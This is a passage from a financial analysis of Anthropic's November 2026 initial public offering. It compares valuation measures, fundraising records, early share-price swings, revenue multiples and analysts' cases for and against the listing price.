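The $1.5 trillion value is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares Anthropic expects to issue, such as stock promised to employees. The $1.3 trillion apparently counts only existing shares. Dividing it by the closing price gives about 13.4 billion shares, roughly 5 billion fewer than the diluted count. Singh's two valuations, $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion, differ for the same reason.

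Counting only existing shares, the listing price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) repeats a BBC comparison in which Anthropic was worth nearly as much as Tesla and Meta. But the usual market values of those companies count only existing shares, and on that basis Anthropic was further behind.

The fully diluted figure is better for judging the price investors paid, because employees will receive most of the promised shares if they stay.

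### Was it the largest IPO?

Anthropic's initial public offering raised more money than any other on record, as long as the extra shares that underwriters can buy are counted for all offerings or for none.

| | Without the extra shares | With the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $75 billion | $85.7 billion |

Anthropic raised about 8% more than SpaceX in initial proceeds and 9% more when the shares sold under the underwriters' option are included. The comparison was confusing on 18 and 19 November because the underwriters had not yet used Anthropic's option, and its $81.3 billion was still below SpaceX's final total of $85.7 billion. CNBC, which Inquisitr cites, specified that the sale was the biggest "by initial proceeds". Once the banks bought the extra shares, Anthropic passed both of SpaceX's totals.

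The $119.5 billion figure is not a fair comparison because it includes shares sold privately, outside the public offering. Anthropic did not set the record for valuation either, since SpaceX was worth more at its own listing. Ortutay reports that SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion on the day Anthropic set its price.

### The first two weeks of trading

Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Harmantas, *Anthropic shares jump 34% in Nasdaq debut after record IPO*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $2.05 trillion, in line with the forecasts from August. The shares dropped to nearly $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026).

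The 17% gain was strong for a day when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI. But people who bought Anthropic shares at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to a fifth of the offer was set aside for individual investors. Those who received shares this way paid only $83 a share.

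The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading (Radar Digital, *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%*, 2026) and dropped below the offer price in Thanksgiving week. On 30 November they rose 15.9% to $106.45, their highest close until then (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). They traded at $112.71 on the morning of 2 December (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026) and reached $123.18 the next day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

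| Date | Share price | Change from $83 | Fully diluted value ($ trillion) | Multiple of October run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | n/a | 1.52 | 19 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | 2.05 | 25 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | 1.78 | 22 |
| 20 November, close | about $88.90 | +7% | 1.63 | 20 |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% | 1.36 | 17 |
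| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | 1.95 | 24 |
| 3 December, high | $123.18 | +48% | 2.26 | 28 |

The last two columns use 18.4 billion shares and the $81 billion run-rate.

Anthropic's value rose by about $900 billion from its low to its high in less than two weeks, though no quarter had ended and investors had no new accounts to explain the change. One reason for such swings is that the public offer covered only about 6% of the fully diluted shares. When few shares are available to trade, a modest change in demand can move the price a lot. Anthropic's employees can begin to sell vested shares after a listing, which will make more shares available over time.

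If Anthropic had sold its shares in the public offer at the first day's closing price of $97.17 instead of $83, it would have received about $15.6 billion more. But it could not have counted on that price, because a week later the shares were trading below $83.

### What investors paid for each dollar of revenue

A valuation multiple is a company's value divided by its revenue, so it depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The table compares the listing with the private funding round in May, for which PitchBook measures the $965 billion valuation against $47 billion of run-rate revenue.

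| Revenue measure | May 2026 ($965 billion) | Listing at $83 ($1.51 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing twelve months | 108 | 43 |
| Latest reported quarter, times four | 51 | 22 |
| Run-rate revenue | 21 | 19 |

For May, the first two rows use revenue up to the end of March. For the listing, they use revenue up to the end of September, which was $35.3 billion over twelve months and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The 19 in the last row is based on the $81 billion run-rate, and rounding that to $80 billion would not change it.

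Between May and November, Anthropic's valuation fell by only about 9% as a multiple of run-rate revenue, which measures the business at about the time of each deal. The multiple of trailing revenue fell by 60%, mostly because the trailing total in May included quarters when the company was a small fraction of its May size.

The multiple fell surprisingly little, from 21 to 19 times the run-rate, given how much growth slowed. The run-rate grew by about a third a month in the first seven months of 2026, but by less than 8% a month from the end of July to the end of October. At the earlier pace, a price of 21 times the current run-rate is less than 9 times the run-rate three months later. At 8% a month, a price of 19 times the current run-rate is still about 15 times the run-rate three months later. Buyers in November therefore paid more than earlier investors for each dollar of sales they could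 expect soon.

Investors in November may still have taken the slowdown into account. Those who bought in May surely did not expect growth of a third a month to last, so their price already reflected part of the slowdown. They were also buying shares in a private company, which are usually cheaper because they are harder to sell. And buyers in November knew that Anthropic had made its first quarterly operating profit, even if a loss followed. Each of these would raise the November multiple relative to May's and hide some of the effect of slower growth.

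The slowdown is clearer when the listing is compared with August's hopes of a $2 trillion valuation. That would have been 31 times the run-rate at the time, against 19 times at the listing. Some of the difference comes from the market fall, and some may come from optimism among backers who already owned shares and had an incentive to talk up their value.

The May investors did well. By the end of October, sales had grown enough that the $965 billion valuation was only 12 times run-rate. For the valuation at $83 to fall to the same multiple after five months, Anthropic's run-rate would have to grow by 9% to 10% a month, to about $127 billion by the end of March 2027. Sales may have grown that fast in October, but probably not in August or September.

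### Damodaran's $1.48 trillion valuation

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who regularly values companies before they list, published the most detailed case for a price near $83. According to 金融界, he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion on 28 October, three weeks before the shares were priced. That is about $81 a share, based on the share count at the listing.

The model assumes that Anthropic's revenue reaches $1 trillion a year in 2036, with an operating margin of 27.5%. Revenue would have to grow by an average of 34% a year from about $53 billion in 2026. The model also assumes that each extra $3 of annual revenue requires $1 of investment, so the growth would require about $315 billion.

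Money that arrives in 2036 is worth less than money today, because investors have to wait for it and may never receive it. Damodaran allows for this with a cost of capital of 9.74% a year, the return that investors would want for taking the risk. At that rate, $1 today has to become $2.53 after ten years. Ignoring any cash paid out or raised in between, the calculation is:

$1.48 trillion × 2.53 ≈ $3.75 trillion

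Anthropic would therefore have to be worth about $3.75 trillion in 2036. With revenue of $1 trillion, its operating profit would be $275 billion, so investors would be paying about 14 times operating profit, which is reasonable for a large, profitable company. The demanding assumptions are that revenue reaches $1 trillion and that Anthropic keeps more than a quarter of it as operating profit, compared with an adjusted margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026.

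Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic's value changed in proportion to revenue, it would be about $0.3 trillion at the low end and $2.2 trillion at the high end. The low-end value would probably be even lower, since many of Anthropic's compute payments are fixed. Most of the model's uncertainty therefore comes from 2036 revenue, which nobody can check for years.

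*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) is more cautious than its headline value suggests. It notes that businesses may cut their spending on AI agents in a recession, that Anthropic's bond rating of BB+ is below investment grade, and that opposition to data centres could make them more expensive. It also misstates the operating loss for the first half of 2026 as over $8 billion, when Anthropic's accounts show $693 million. The larger figure seems to be the net loss excluding only the largest non-cash charge, so it still includes other financing items. The error hardly affects a valuation that depends on profits in the 2030s, but it makes the business look much less profitable today than it is.

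In an earlier post, Damodaran had predicted that investors would price Anthropic rather than value it, meaning that they would apply a multiple to a popular measure such as run-rate revenue instead of estimating the cash the company will eventually produce. The reported reliance on a 2028 revenue forecast fits that prediction.

### Other arguments for the price

In *Chasing New Frontiers*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) expects Anthropic to keep gaining market share among businesses. Khan gives three reasons: most companies have only begun to use AI, they will pay extra for the most capable models, and Anthropic can build its own applications for professions such as law and finance, as it did for programmers with Claude Code. Khan says the company has a "narrow moat", Morningstar's term for a competitive advantage that should keep returns above the cost of capital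 for about ten years.

The evidence so far supports the first reason better than the second, given the ninefold rise in existing customers' spending and the summer's move to cheaper models. The third has a drawback, since Anthropic's own applications may push customers with competing products towards rivals, as happened with Spellbook.

The seven companies in the private sale invested $26.0 billion at the sale price. This is weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than a purchase by a pension fund with no other connection to the company would be, because several of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. These suppliers benefit when Anthropic has more cash to spend, whatever happens to the shares.

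Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives & Co. told Ortutay that the pricing showed "strong demand among investors". His comment is accurate but includes no estimate of what the company is worth. Rich Lesser, global chair of Boston Consulting Group, expected the valuations of AI companies to rise and fall for years, with more ups than downs. Neither comment in Ortutay's article includes a forecast of growth or profit. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, was more guarded and told Stan that the listing was only the beginning of reassuring the market about AI.

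### Arguments against it

Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Hobbs mentioned the many unknowns about the size of the market and how well Anthropic can defend its position, two questions that Khan answers optimistically.

Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, made a different argument that would apply to almost any new listing. He advised investors to think twice about buying in the offer or soon afterwards, because a better price often comes later. This was good advice for anyone tempted by the first trade at $111.50, since the shares were 34% cheaper at their low the following week. But investors who waited until December had to pay more than the offer price, and Fisher was talking about a much longer wait than two weeks. Neither Hobbs nor Fisher relied on a forecast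 of revenue or margins.

The finance writer Ludovic Phalippou doubts that such forecasts are worth making and instead works backwards from the price in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026). At 25 times annual profit, a company worth $1.4 trillion needs about $56 billion of net profit a year, which requires $280 billion of revenue at a 20% profit margin. At the final valuation of $1.51 trillion, the same calculation gives about $60 billion of profit and $302 billion of revenue, or 3.7 times the October run-rate.

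Phalippou accepts that Anthropic could reach these numbers, but sees no evidence for assigning sensible probabilities to them. Damodaran's revenue estimates vary by a factor of seven and a half, which supports this view. Still, an investor has to decide whether to buy, and a model with visible assumptions at least shows what the decision depends on. Phalippou's own valuation of under $1 billion comes without a model and is hard to take literally for a company with more than $100 billion of cash.

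Phalippou's stronger argument is that if customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good, competition will push prices down, and chip makers and cloud companies may keep most of the profit. In March 2026, the four leading AI companies were within 22 points of each other on Arena, a public ranking, from Anthropic at 1,503 to OpenAI at 1,481. Those scores are old for this industry, and small gaps in general scores can hide larger ones in coding, where Anthropic probably earns much of its money. But the summer's price cuts are consistent with Phalippou's argument.

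ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) made a similar case against the $2 trillion target. It warned that free open-source models, a price war and finance chiefs who doubt the returns on AI could all keep revenue below the projected $200 billion. Buyers ultimately paid a quarter less than the target, which addressed part of this objection.

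### How much depends on the margin

Readers can compare these views with Etzioni's calculator, which estimates Anthropic's value from its 2028 revenue, its profit margin, and the multiple that investors will pay for each dollar of profit. The table takes the reported revenue forecast as $195 billion and shows the multiple needed to justify a value of $1.51 trillion.

| Profit margin in 2028 | Profit ($ billion) | Multiple of profit needed |
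|---|---|---|
| 15%, the adjusted margin in the third quarter | 29 | 52 |
| 20%, as in Phalippou's example | 39 | 39 |
| 27.5%, as in Damodaran's model | 54 | 28 |
| 31% | 60 | 25 |

The margins are not quite comparable, because only Phalippou's is after tax. Even so, if Anthropic met the 2028 revenue forecast at the third quarter's margin, investors that year would still have to pay 52 times profit for the shares to be worth their listing price, and buyers at the listing would have gained nothing in two years. Investors would have to believe in much more growth after 2028, or in much better margins.

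Cape Fear Advisors estimated the yearly return for an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation and held for ten years. It assumed that after the first year, revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If first-year revenue is about $82 billion, the investor would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

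Buying at the lower listing price of $1.51 trillion instead of $2 trillion adds about three percentage points to the annual return, if everything else stays the same. The weak case then returns roughly 5% to 7.5% a year, so even buyers who expected the slowdown to continue could hope to at least match the return on government bonds.

By early December, that advantage had gone. At the high of $123.18 a share, Anthropic was worth about $2.26 trillion, more than the price Cape Fear Advisors tested. That valuation was also close to the one Damodaran's model gives if revenue reaches $1.5 trillion in 2036, the top of the range.
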